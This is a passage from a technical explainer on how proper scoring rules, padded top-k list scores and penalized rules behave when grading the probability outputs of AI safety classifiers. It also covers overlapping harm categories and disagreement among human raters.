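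People disagree about whether a score should depend only on the probability assigned to the observed class. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, a position Gneiting and Raftery call "subject to debate". With three or more classes, the logarithmic score is the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the observed class's probability, apart from changes of scale and additions that don't depend on the forecast.

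Suppose a score *s*(*q*(*y*)) depends only on the probability *q*(*y*) assigned to the observed class *y*. For the true distribution *p* to be the best forecast, moving a little probability from one class to another must not improve the expected score, so *p*(*y*) times the slope of *s* at *p*(*y*) must be the same for every class. Only multiples of the logarithm satisfy this condition for every true distribution. The argument does not apply to two classes, because one probability determines the other and so every score depends only on the observed class's probability.

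The rules also differ in how they treat extreme mistakes. The Brier score lies between 0 and 2. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a class occurs after the classifier gave it zero probability. One such message makes the average for the whole test infinite. This problem arises in practice with guards such as GuardReasoner-VL, because Na found that almost all of its scores were at 0 or 1. An evaluator can replace zeros with a small positive number, but the choice of number affects the result. If one message in a hundred belongs to a class that the classifier gave zero probability, replacing zero with 10⁻⁶ adds 0.14 to the average, and replacing it with 10⁻¹⁵ adds 0.35.

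For yes-or-no questions, one can say exactly which decisions each rule emphasizes. A filter with threshold *t* makes sense when a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 0.25 fits an operator who considers a miss three times as bad. One can score a classifier for this operator alone by assigning a penalty of 0.75 to each miss and 0.25 to each false alarm. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* describes the family of such scores, one for each threshold. All of them are proper but not strictly proper, for the same reason that accuracy is not.

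Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every well-behaved proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted mixture of these single-threshold scores. The mixture is strictly proper if every range of thresholds gets some weight. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.50. An operator who acts on even a small probability of harm therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

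The choice of scoring rule can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose one forecast for the choke question is correct except that it gives "weapons" 0.0002 instead of 0.02 and adds the difference to "safe". A second forecast is correct except that it gives "safe" 0.55 instead of 0.60 and "violence" 0.30 instead of 0.25.

| Forecast | Expected Brier loss from misreporting | Expected logarithmic loss from misreporting |
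|---|---|---|
| Weapons a hundred times too low | 0.0008 | 0.073 |
| "Safe" 0.05 too low, violence 0.05 too high | 0.0050 | 0.007 |

The forecast that almost rules out weapons has the better Brier score, and the other forecast has the better logarithmic score. More data would not resolve this disagreement, since these are already expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules agree only about the perfect forecast and can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. An operator who is most worried about missing a weapons request should use the logarithmic score here, while one who mainly decides between allowing a message and reviewing it for violence could reasonably use the Brier score.

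### Adding a penalty for the wrong top class

Some developers want a score that also favors forecasts that give the correct class the highest probability. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) gives an example with three classes in which the second is correct. A forecast of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 ranks the correct class first, while a forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 ranks it second. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.653 for the first forecast and 0.520 for the second, so the forecast with the wrong top class scores better. The logarithmic score ranks them the same way.

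Some researchers call a scoring rule "superior" if every forecast that gives the correct class the highest probability scores better than every forecast that doesn't. To achieve this, they add a fixed penalty whenever the top class is wrong. The penalty equals the worst score that a forecast with the correct top class can receive, which is (*c* − 1)/*c* for the Brier score and ln *c* for the logarithmic score, where *c* is the number of classes. For six classes, the penalties are 0.833 and 1.792.

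Ahmadian and colleagues tested the penalized scores on nine datasets, mostly of sensor readings, by using each score to decide which version of a neural network to keep. In all 18 comparisons, the versions chosen with the penalized Brier score had a higher F1 score, by 0.03 to 7.14 points. F1 measures how well labels match the truth and doesn't take probabilities into account, so these results are some evidence that the penalty helps to pick networks with good labels, but not that it improves their probabilities.

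The original proof that the penalized rules are still strictly proper contains a mistake. It assumes that a truthful forecast has the same expected score with and without the penalty, but this is true only if the top class is certain. On the choke question, a truthful forecast incurs the penalty 40% of the time, which raises its expected Brier score from 0.568 to 0.901.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) gives a valid proof that the Brier and logarithmic scores remain strictly proper when the penalty is added, provided a fixed rule decides which class counts as the top one when several are tied. The penalty is then a multiple of the zero-one loss, which is proper, so no forecast has a smaller expected penalty than the true probabilities. Every other forecast has a strictly worse expected Brier or logarithmic score, so its expected total is also strictly worse. This argument works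 for a penalty of any size.

The proof fails for the published code, which treats a forecast as correct whenever the true class is among those tied for the highest probability. With ties handled this way, the rules are not even proper, because a forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving every class the same probability. On the choke question, this uniform forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.833, which beats the truthful forecast's 0.901. Giving "safe" and violence 0.425 each and leaving the other four classes unchanged lowers the expected score further, to 0.754. The penalized logarithmic score has the same flaw, with an expected score of 1.792 for the uniform forecast and 1.816 for the truthful one.

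Treating every tie as wrong makes the zero-one score improper. If two classes each have a true probability of 0.50, a truthful forecast is always penalized, while a report of 0.501 and 0.499 is penalized only half the time. Gneiting and Raftery's version of the score splits the credit equally among tied classes. This keeps the score proper because the classes tied for the highest probability in a truthful forecast are equally likely.

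Ahmadian points out that a neural network with real-valued outputs almost never produces an exact tie, so the flaw did not affect the reported experiments. Ties may be more likely with safety classifiers. A model that gives its confidence in round numbers can easily output "50%", and an operator who estimates a probability by running a guard ten times can get each label five times.

The published penalty is also larger than necessary. With more than two classes, the best Brier score that a forecast with a wrong top class can approach is 0.5, when the true class and one other class each have almost exactly half the probability. Ahmadian shows that the penalty only has to exceed the gap between this value and (*c* − 1)/*c*. For six classes the gap is 0.333, so the published penalty is two and a half times as large as necessary. For two classes, such as safe and unsafe, the gap is zero, so the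 right label already gets the better score without a penalty unless there is a tie.

A larger penalty makes the score more like a count of errors. Ahmadian found that networks chosen with larger penalties had higher average F1 scores in tests with ten classes, but chance could explain the differences. The pattern did not appear in a test with 47 classes.

"Superiority" may also not be worth having for a safety filter. In the example with three classes, the forecast with the wrong top class gave the correct class 0.49, while the forecast with the right top class gave it 0.34. If the correct class were a kind of harm and the filter acted at 0.40, only the forecast with the wrong top class would have triggered it. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty amounts to extra weight on a threshold of 0.50, which many filters do not use. An operator who blocks at 0.25 could instead add the single-threshold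 score for 0.25 to the Brier score. The sum is strictly proper by the same argument, and it puts the extra weight on the threshold the filter uses.

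## How to score a list of only the likeliest categories

The Brier and logarithmic scores require a probability for every class. If a classifier's output for the choke question is "safe 0.60, violence 0.25", four classes are blank. Counting the blanks as zeros would be wrong, because 0.15 of the probability is unassigned. To grade such lists, an operator needs a score whose expected value is best when the list is correct, just as a proper scoring rule's is best when the full distribution is correct. Some kinds of partial report have no such score.

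### Which features of a distribution a score can reward

A functional is a feature of a distribution that a forecast may report, such as the average of a numerical outcome or the most likely class. A scoring function turns the reported value and the observed outcome into a number, and lower is again better. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if, whatever the true distribution, no report has a lower expected score than the correct value, and strictly consistent if every incorrect value has a higher expected score. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function. Strictly proper scoring rules are strictly consistent scoring functions for forecasts that report the whole distribution.

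The zero-one loss elicits the most likely class, because reporting that class gives the lowest expected loss. On the choke question, the expected loss is 0.40 for "safe", 0.75 for "violence" and 0.91 for "self-harm". If two classes tie for most likely, either is a correct report. The zero-one loss cannot single out the true full distribution, but it is the right loss for an operator who asks only for a label.

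Other features are not elicitable. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) contrasts the mean, which the squared error elicits, with the variance, which no scoring function elicits. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, use a standard test called convex level sets. If two distributions have the same value of a feature, every mixture of them must have that value too. Elicitable features pass this test because the expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under its two parts, so a report that is best under both parts is also best under the mixture. The variance fails because an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25.

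The same test rules out reporting only a classifier's confidence in the most likely class, without naming the class. If one message is certainly safe and another is certainly violent, the correct confidence is 1 for both, but for an even mixture of those two distributions it is 0.50. No scoring function can therefore reward honest confidence figures on their own. Adding the name of the class solves the problem, because "safe, 0.60" is a probabilistic top-1 list, and Resin proved that top-*k* lists are elicitable for every *k*.

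### Filling in the unlisted classes

The crudest way to score a list is to check whether the observed class is on it. *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) studies this top-*k* loss, which is 0 if the class is on the list and 1 if it is not. On the choke question, a list of "safe" and "violence" has an expected loss of 0.15, and no other pair has a lower one. But the loss ignores the stated probabilities, so "safe 0.99, violence 0.01" has the same expected loss as the correct probabilities. The top-*k* loss is consistent for probabilistic top-*k* lists, as Resin notes, but not strictly consistent.

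Resin's solution is to complete the list and then apply an ordinary scoring rule. Suppose there are *m* classes, and the *k* listed ones have a total probability of *L*. Padding gives each unlisted class an equal share of the rest:

*π* = (1 − *L*) / (*m* − *k*)

For "safe 0.60, violence 0.25" this share is 0.15 / 4, or 0.0375. Putting the completed distribution into the Brier score gives the padded Brier score:

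*B*(list, *y*) = 1 + the sum of the squared listed probabilities + (1 − *L*)² / (*m* − *k*) − 2*q*(*y*)

Here *q*(*y*) is the stated probability of the observed class if the list includes it, and *π* if not. The padded logarithmic score is −ln *q*(*y*), which for an unlisted class equals ln(*m* − *k*) − ln(1 − *L*). The two-class list then has these scores:

| Observed class | Padded Brier score | Padded logarithmic score |
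|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.228 | 0.511 |
| Violence | 0.928 | 1.386 |
| Any of the other four | 1.353 | 3.283 |

A list is true if it names *k* of the most likely classes and gives each its true probability. It is valid if it would be true for at least one distribution, and padding works only for valid lists. For a list to be valid, *π* must be no larger than the smallest listed probability, because otherwise some unlisted class must be more likely than a listed one.

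One of Resin's examples shows why invalid lists need separate treatment. Four classes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and a forecaster lists the first and the last with their correct probabilities. Padding splits the remaining 0.4 evenly between the other two classes, which restores the true distribution exactly and gives an expected Brier score of 0.660. A true top-2 list, with 0.5 and 0.2, becomes 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 after padding, and its expected score is 0.665. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would do better by listing the least likely class in place of a likelier one.

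### Why the true list has the best expected score

Resin's proof covers every symmetric proper rule, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. A rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the classes does not change the scores.

When all the probabilities stated in a valid list are correct, its expected score depends on the total unlisted probability, not on how that probability is divided. This holds whether or not the list names the most likely classes. Padding gives the unlisted classes equal probabilities, so a symmetric rule produces the same score whichever of them occurs. The expected score equals the entropy of the padded distribution. For the two-class list, this is 0.572 whether self-harm has 0.09 of the remaining 0.15 or all of it. Using the score therefore doesn't require believing that hate and self-harm are equally likely.

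Among these lists, the true one leaves the least probability unlisted, so its padded distribution is the most concentrated. It majorizes the others, which means that adding up its probabilities from the largest down gives a running total at least as high as theirs at every step. The running totals begin 0.60, 0.85 and 0.89 for "safe 0.60, violence 0.25", and 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77 for "safe 0.60, self-harm 0.09". A symmetric concave entropy function is never higher for the more concentrated of two such distributions, and it is lower if the scoring rule is strictly proper. The expected Brier scores for these two lists are 0.572 and 0.608.

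The same reasoning shows that a longer true list never has a worse expected score than a shorter one, a property Resin calls comparability. Adding the next likeliest class makes the padded distribution more concentrated, or leaves it unchanged if that class already had exactly the padded share. For the Brier score, the gain has a simple form. If *n* classes are unlisted and the next one has probability *p*, listing it lowers the expected score by

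(*n* / (*n* − 1)) × (*p* − *π*)²

Adding violence to "safe 0.60" therefore gains 5/4 × (0.25 − 0.08)², or 0.036.

The remaining lists have incorrect probabilities. Suppose someone corrects the probabilities on such a list but keeps its classes. If the corrected list is valid, its expected score is better than the original's, by the tangent argument for proper rules. If it is invalid because it names unlikely classes, Resin removes the least likely ones until it becomes valid, and shows that the shortened list still has a better expected score than the original. The shortened list can do no better than the true list of its own length, which by comparability can do no better than the true list of length *k*. Every incorrect valid list therefore has a worse (higher) expected score than a true one, provided the underlying rule is strictly proper.

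### How much a longer list gains

These are the expected scores for truthful reports on the choke question. A bare label again counts as a probability of 1. Padding turns an empty list into equal probabilities for all classes, and Resin suggests that such a list can represent a refusal to answer.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 0.833 | 1.792 |
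| Label "safe" | 0.800 | infinite |
| Top-1 list | 0.608 | 1.317 |
| Top-2 list | 0.572 | 1.146 |
| Top-3 list | 0.568 | 1.105 |
| Full distribution | 0.568 | 1.099 |

Reporting the classifier's actual probability of 0.60 for "safe" gives the largest improvement over reporting the label alone. Adding violence to the list helps further. Adding a third class improves the Brier score by only 0.004, and adding all the rest improves it by 0.0002.

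Comparability holds only for the expected scores of true lists, so a longer list can score worse if the classifier gets the next class wrong. For example, a classifier that confuses the two most likely harms and reports "safe 0.60, self-harm 0.25" has an expected Brier score of 0.640, which is worse than if it had stopped after "safe". A correct longer list can also score worse on a single message. If the message turns out to be fraud, the true top-2 list scores 1.353 and the true top-1 list scores 1.232.

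With comparable scores, an operator can compare a guard that reports one class with a guard that reports three without first cutting both lists to the same length. Resin recommends the Brier version for such comparisons, partly because it gives bare labels a finite score, so labels, lists and full distributions all fit on one scale.

Another reason is that a list that covers most of the probability gets almost the best possible Brier score. Suppose the unlisted probability *α* is smaller than every listed probability. The gap between the expected scores of the list and the full distribution is widest when a single class holds all of *α*, and it is then *α*² − *απ*. The full distribution's expected score is the best possible one, and it is at least 2*α*(1 − *α*), which is more than *α* because *α* is below one half. The list's expected score therefore exceeds the best possible score by a proportion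 smaller than *α*. For the top-2 list on the choke question, the bound is 15% and the actual excess is 0.7%.

The logarithmic score has no such bound. In one of Resin's examples, the first of five classes has a probability of 0.99 and the second has 0.01. A true top-1 list leaves out only that 0.01, and its expected Brier score is 0.4% above the optimum, but its expected logarithmic score is 25% above. Padding divides the 0.01 among four classes, so the second class gets a quarter of its true probability, and the increase in the logarithmic score depends on that ratio. Resin also points out that small probabilities are hard to estimate from limited data, which is a reason not to let them dominate a comparison.

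Resin considers it an advantage that the padded Brier score offers "little incentive to provide unreasonably large top lists". For a safety filter, this is also a drawback. Many messages resemble Resin's example, with a probability near 0.99 for "safe" and a small remainder that may or may not belong to requests for help with a weapon. The padded Brier score hardly changes when a classifier assigns that remainder to the correct category. An operator who cares about the remainder can use the logarithmic version, but then can't include bare labels in the comparison.

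### Lists that leave out "safe"

A moderation tool might return only harms, since those are what a reviewer wants to see. For the choke question, it would report "violence 0.25, self-harm 0.09". Both probabilities are correct, but the list is invalid because dividing the remaining 0.66 evenly among the other four classes gives each 0.165, which is more than the 0.09 for self-harm.

Resin's repair removes the class with the lowest stated probability, and repeats this until the list is valid. Here one removal is enough, because "violence 0.25" leaves 0.15 for each of the other five classes. The operator scores this shorter list and adds a fixed penalty. Without the penalty, the expected Brier score would be 0.825, barely better than the 0.833 for an empty list, because the tool left out the class that holds 60% of the probability.

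The repair alone makes the score consistent, but strict consistency requires the penalty. Resin gives an example with true probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The list "first class 0.4, second class 0.1" is wrong and invalid. Removing the second class leaves "first class 0.4", which padding turns into the true probabilities. Without a penalty, the wrong list would therefore score the same as the correct one. Any penalty above zero prevents this tie, but the theory does not determine how large the penalty should be. When classifiers return many invalid lists, its size could determine which classifier ranks higher. Reporting the share of invalid lists alongside the average score would be sensible.

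A harms-only list makes more sense as a forecast of what kind of harm a message contains, given that it contains some. Guards that write "unsafe" before naming a category already produce such conditional probabilities. An operator can score them in two parts:

1. On every message, apply the binary Brier score to the probability of harm, which is 0.40 for the choke question.
2. On harmful messages only, apply the padded Brier score to the list of harms, using conditional probabilities and leaving "safe" out of the set of classes.

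Dividing by 0.40 turns the list into "violence 0.625, self-harm 0.225". Hate, weapons and fraud share the remaining 0.15, or 0.05 each, so the list is now valid. Correct reports minimize the expected score of each part, and therefore the expected sum. No other report does as well, as long as the message has some chance of being harmful. Alternatively, the tool can add "safe" to its original list, making it the true top-3 list.

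### Lists that leave out a rare, severe harm

Even a true list can omit the category an operator is most concerned about. The true top-3 list for the choke question leaves out weapons, and its expected score would be the same whether weapons had a probability of 0.02 or all 0.06 of the unlisted probability. Grading such lists therefore cannot show whether the classifier distinguishes these two cases.

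A classifier that lists the severe harm anyway gets a worse score. For example, "safe 0.60, weapons 0.02" is invalid because the other four classes would get 0.095 each, more than the 0.02 given to weapons. The repair removes weapons from the list, and the penalty then gives the classifier a worse score than one that listed only "safe 0.60".

An obvious remedy is to make errors on severe classes count for more. The Brier score allows this for full distributions. Give each class *z* a positive weight *w*(*z*) and multiply its squared gap by that weight. The expected loss from misreporting is then the sum of *w*(*z*) × (*q*(*z*) − *p*(*z*))², which is still zero only for the true distribution. (Multiplying a message's entire score by the severity of its observed class does not work even for full distributions, because that makes the rule improper.)

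For padded lists, the first step of the proof fails when weights are unequal, because the score for an unlisted class now depends on which class it is. The division of the unlisted probability therefore matters. Consistency fails too, as the choke question shows. Suppose weapons has a weight of 10, every other class has a weight of 1, and the classifier reports a top-1 list. Padding the truthful "safe 0.60" gives weapons 0.08, four times its true probability, and the weight increases the penalty for that gap. Although the operator raised the weight on weapons out of caution, the score now rewards the classifier for overstating "safe", which shrinks the padding. The truthful list has an expected score of 0.817, while the best report, "safe 0.669", has 0.809.

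The same problem can arise with other numbers. A small change in a listed probability alters the padding of every unlisted class. When the listed probabilities are the true ones, the effects of this on the expected score cancel only if the weighted sum of (*π* − *p*(*z*)) over the unlisted classes is zero. With equal weights, the sum is always zero because *π* is the average of the unlisted probabilities. If two unlisted classes have different weights, the sum is nonzero for some distributions, and some false list then gets a better expected score than the true one. So for any list that names at least one class and leaves out at least two, the weighted padded Brier score is consistent only if all the weights are equal. A list that leaves out just one class is unaffected because it determines the full distribution.

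Large weights can also change which classes are in the best list. If self-harm has a weight above about 14 and the other classes have a weight of 1, "safe 0.60, self-harm 0.09" has a better expected score than "safe 0.60, violence 0.25". Some operators would welcome that, but the score then no longer rewards listing the most likely classes. A reader who assumes the list contains the most likely classes would wrongly conclude that self-harm is more likely than violence.

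Weighted padding fails, but ordinary padding still elicits the list. An operator can keep the unweighted score for the list and ask the classifier a separate yes-or-no question about each severe harm on every message. The classifier might then report "safe 0.60, violence 0.25" and, separately, "weapons 0.02". The binary Brier score for the weapons question can have any positive weight, because it does not involve padding. Each score is strictly consistent for its own report, so their sum is strictly consistent for the two reports together.

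### Lists that must cover a given share of the probability

A fixed list length doesn't suit every message. One class is enough for a message with a 99% probability of being safe, while the choke question needs three classes to cover 90% of the probability and four to cover 95%. Resin defines a top-*β* list as the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least *β*. The padded scores are not consistent for top-*β* lists, because a longer true list never has a worse expected score. They therefore don't penalize a classifier for listing more classes than the coverage level requires. Resin left open whether any other score could elicit such lists.

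The closest results are about sets without probabilities attached. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* that the shortest interval with a given chance of containing a numerical outcome is not elicitable on broad families of distributions. They extended part of the argument to the smallest regions of any shape.

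The core of the argument applies to a filter with two classes, "safe" and "harmful", and a coverage level of 95%. When the probability of "safe" is exactly 0.95, the correct set contains only "safe", so that set must have a strictly better expected score than the set of both classes. When the probability is even slightly lower, the correct set contains both classes, so the ranking must reverse. No score with finite expected values can meet both requirements, because its expected value changes smoothly with the true probability and the ranking therefore cannot reverse so abruptly.

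Attaching probabilities removes the contradiction in this two-class case. "Safe 0.95" implies 0.05 for "harmful", so every top-*β* list determines the full distribution, and a strictly proper rule can grade it. The operator would give a very bad score to any list whose length does not match its stated probabilities. With three or more classes, a short list no longer determines the full distribution, and the argument about bare sets does not settle whether a strictly proper rule can grade it. No later paper appears to have answered Resin's question.

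A practical alternative is to penalize longer lists. Mao and colleagues study losses that trade off the chance of missing the true class against the number of classes listed, so the length can vary from one input to the next. In a simple version, the loss is a fixed penalty for each class listed, plus 1 if the list misses the observed class. Listing a class then lowers the expected loss exactly when its probability exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 per class, the best list for the choke question is "safe", violence and self-harm.

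The charges can differ between classes without causing the problem that severity weights did, because this loss involves no padding. If the operator lowers the charge for weapons to 0.01, the best list also includes weapons, whose true probability is 0.02. The best list then contains every class whose probability exceeds the threshold set for that class, which is closer to what a filter needs than a list of the most likely classes. The loss does not grade stated probabilities, so the operator would have to score those separately.

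### Use on real predictions

Resin worked with invented distributions and left the study of real predictions to future research. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), on the calibration of forecasts that rank labels, cites Resin's paper, but no one appears to have used padded scores to grade a safety classifier. One likely reason is that most guards have few enough categories to report a probability for each. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes listing and scoring every possible answer as generally impractical when there are very many, as with open-ended questions to a language model. A guard with 14 categories has that many possible answers only if it treats every combination of categories as a separate class.

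*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a similar score for training language models, the calibration rewards that MIT EECS described. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that value and the model's stated confidence. A model maximizes its expected reward by giving the likeliest answer with its true probability, so the reward elicits a top-1 list without padding.

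*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended this to *K* answers. The model earns a point for each correct answer it lists and loses the average squared gap over the listed answers. When only one answer can be correct, an answer listed with its true probability *p* adds *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the expected reward. This amount grows with *p*, so the best list of length *K* names the *K* likeliest answers with their true probabilities. The reward is therefore strictly consistent for top-*K* lists, like the padded scores. It doesn't require a count of the possible classes or a rule for invalid lists.

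Padding is still better for comparing lists of different lengths. On the choke question, the truthful top-2 list has an expected reward of 0.64. A list that gives each of the six classes a probability of one sixth has an expected reward of 0.86, even though it contains no information, because it always includes the right class. The padded Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two lists correctly, with 0.572 for the truthful list and 0.833 for the uniform one.

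Puri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give three answers at a time. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be correct, they compared the model's stated chance that at least one answer was right with how often at least one was. The average gap, measured after grouping the forecasts into bins, was 0.02 when the reward included a confidence term and 0.13 when it did not. Longer lists do not always produce better confidence figures. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) asked a smaller Qwen3 model for its top two or top four answers to multiple-choice questions, and the Brier score for the final answer was 0.236 with two and 0.240 with four.

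The trained model did much worse on trivia questions from which Puri and colleagues had removed some of the necessary information. Its three answers included the correct one less than 30% of the time, but its confidence figures for them tended to add up to 1, and the average gap was 0.44. The reward should have discouraged this tendency, but training did not remove it. A guard with the same tendency would assign no probability to the harms it had not listed, and its padded logarithmic score would be infinite the first time one of them occurred.

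## What the forecast is scored against: overlapping categories and disputed labels

In the choke question, every message belongs to exactly one of six classes. In practice, though, a threat against a religious group is both violent and hateful, and two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a cruel joke breaks the policy at all. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as the outcome before a score can be meaningful.

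### Messages that break several rules

Harm categories overlap in most safety datasets. The categories in *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of questions and answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm, are not exclusive, and its labels for hate speech and discrimination have a correlation of 0.408. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, used 19 categories and found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, although most other pairs had low or negative correlations. They noticed a trade-off between dividing harm finely and keeping the categories separate. Some overlap comes from the definitions. In RabakBench, the multilingual test set that *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduces, physical violence overlaps most with the more serious of two levels of hate, which covers harm or violence against protected groups.

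One way to restore exclusive classes is to treat every combination of categories as its own class, as Resin does. "Violence only" is then one class, "violence and hate" is another, and the empty set means "safe". Every proper scoring rule applies unchanged. But each added category doubles the number of classes. *DuoGuard*'s 12 categories give 4,096 classes, and Ji and colleagues' 19 categories give 524,288, so no realistic test set could check most of the probabilities. A classifier could instead report only the few most likely combinations and receive a padded score. Resin notes that one existing method already produces such lists, but that researchers have compared its output using measures that ignore the probabilities.

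The usual alternative is to score each category as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the scores. The expected sum is lowest when every category's probability is correct, and 12 probabilities are much easier to estimate than one for each of the 4,096 possible combinations. However, the sum does not reflect how often the categories occur together.

As an example of what this leaves out, suppose violence and hate each have a probability of 0.5. A classifier that reports 0.5 for both gets a binary Brier score of 0.25 for each category, whether or not the category applies to the message.

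| How the two harms occur | Chance of any harm | Summed binary Brier score | Brier score over label sets, true distribution | Brier score over label sets, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Independently | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Never together | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Suppose a classifier assigns a message a probability of one half for each of two categories of harm, and both probabilities are correct. The chance that the message is harmful at all can be anywhere from one half, if the harms always occur together, to one, if they never do. The sum of the two categories' Brier scores is the same in every case. Scoring a forecast over the four possible label sets (neither harm, only the first, only the second, or both) distinguishes these cases. If the harms always occur together, a forecast that matches this has an expected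 Brier score of 0.50, while a forecast that they never occur together has 1.50, and lower is better.

The logarithmic score has a similar gap. The sum of the category scores equals the score of a forecast that multiplies the category probabilities as if they were independent. When the harms always or never occur together, this sum is 1.386, compared with 0.693 for the true distribution over label sets. The category probabilities are already correct, so adjusting them cannot close this gap.

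Label sets have a drawback too, because the Brier score treats all wrong sets alike. A classifier that assigns probability 1 to the set "violent and hateful" scores 2 whether the message is only violent or only fraudulent. The summed binary score is 1 for the violent message and 3 for the fraudulent one. Ji and colleagues report that their classifier named exactly the right set of categories 71.3% of the time, a measure that also gives no credit for partly correct sets. They attribute the classifier's errors partly to overlaps between categories.

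For most filters, a good compromise is to keep the separate categories and add the probability that the message breaks at least one rule. With two categories, this third probability determines the whole distribution, because the chance of both harms is the sum of the two categories' probabilities minus the chance of at least one harm. With 12 categories, it leaves the probabilities of many combinations undetermined, but the filter still has the number it needs to decide whether to block or allow the message.

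A classifier that estimates each category separately can produce inconsistent probabilities. For example, it might give violence 0.50 and any harm 0.30, even though every violent message is harmful. Changing both numbers to 0.40 improves the summed Brier score whatever the true labels are, so an operator can correct such forecasts without knowing the labels. The score, where lower is better, falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the message is harmless, from 0.74 to 0.52 if it is harmful but not violent, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is violent.

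### Detecting harm, then naming it

When a guard writes "unsafe" before naming a category, the logarithmic scores for the two stages add up to the score for a single-stage forecast. On the choke question, the correct probabilities are 0.40 for harm and 0.625 for violence given harm. If the message is violent, the two stages score 0.916 and 0.470, which sum to the single-stage score of −ln 0.25 = 1.386. If the message is safe, there is no second stage, and both methods score 0.511.

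This lets an operator see where a guard's score comes from. For a perfect guard, the expected score of 1.099 on the choke question consists of 0.673 for detecting harm and 0.426 for naming its category. The same addition works for a guard that writes several categories in a row, but "violence, hate" and "hate, violence" are the same label set, so the operator has to add the probabilities of both orders before taking the logarithm.

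The Brier score does not split this way, so scoring each stage separately, as with the lists that name only harms, changes how much the categories matter. Suppose a guard gets the probability of harm, *r*, right but misjudges the categories. In a single-stage score, the expected loss is *r*² times the squared error in the conditional category probabilities. In a two-stage score, it is *r* times that error, because the second stage counts only when the message is harmful. The two-stage score gives category errors 2.5 times as much weight when *r* is 0.40, and 100 times as much when *r* is 0.01. An operator who wants to distinguish weapons requests from fraud among messages that are probably safe has good reason to use the two-stage score.

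### Why F1 can reward the wrong set

Developers often grade sets of labels with F1. For a single message, F1 is twice the number of categories that the predicted and true sets share, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Higher is better, and 1 is a perfect match.

Resin gives an example in which the most likely set of labels does not have the highest expected F1. With harm categories in place of Resin's numbered labels, every message is violent and also belongs to exactly one other category: hate with probability 0.28, or self-harm, weapons or fraud with probability 0.24 each. Predicting the most likely set, "violence and hate", gives an F1 of 1 when it is right and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.64. Predicting only "violence" always gives two thirds, or about 0.67.

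A set of labels that never occurs therefore gets the better F1. Resin concludes that it is questionable to grade the same predictions by both F1 and exact matches, since different answers score best on each. A developer who tunes a safety classifier for F1 risks teaching it to leave out the uncertain category, even when that category determines whether the user sees a crisis line number.

### Whose judgment counts

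Everything so far assumes that someone knows which rules a message broke. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested how far people agree by having 123 raters in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 judgments of each conversation, compared with the three to five that most projects collect. Just over 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

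Trust and safety experts labeled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. A classifier that perfectly predicted the majority's label would therefore look poor to an operator who trusts the experts.

The number of raters matters as well. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would object to a message, and the operator draws raters at random from this large pool. The "true probability" of a harmful label then depends on how the operator turns votes into a label:

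| What counts as a harmful label | True probability |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rater objects | 0.40 |
| Most of 3 raters object | 0.35 |
| Most of 5 raters object | 0.32 |
| Most of 104 raters object | about 0.015 |
| Most of the whole pool objects | 0 |

If 40% of raters would assign a message to a category, a forecast of 0.40 is right for the label of one randomly chosen rater but far too high for the majority label of a large panel. The majority label also doesn't show how divided the raters were, so an operator who wants to send disputed messages to a human reviewer should have the classifier forecast the share of raters who would assign the category.

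The Brier score is easy to compute against a share of votes. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a "soft" version that squares the gap between the forecast and the share of votes for each class. For a yes-or-no question with forecast *x* and share *s*, the soft score is (*x* − *s*)². The ordinary binary Brier score, averaged over all the individual votes, is higher by *s*(1 − *s*) whatever the forecast, so the two scores rank classifiers in the same order. But their values differ, so a soft score from one paper can't be compared directly with an ordinary score from another. At a share of 0.40, for example, a perfect forecast has a soft score of 0 and an ordinary score of 0.24.

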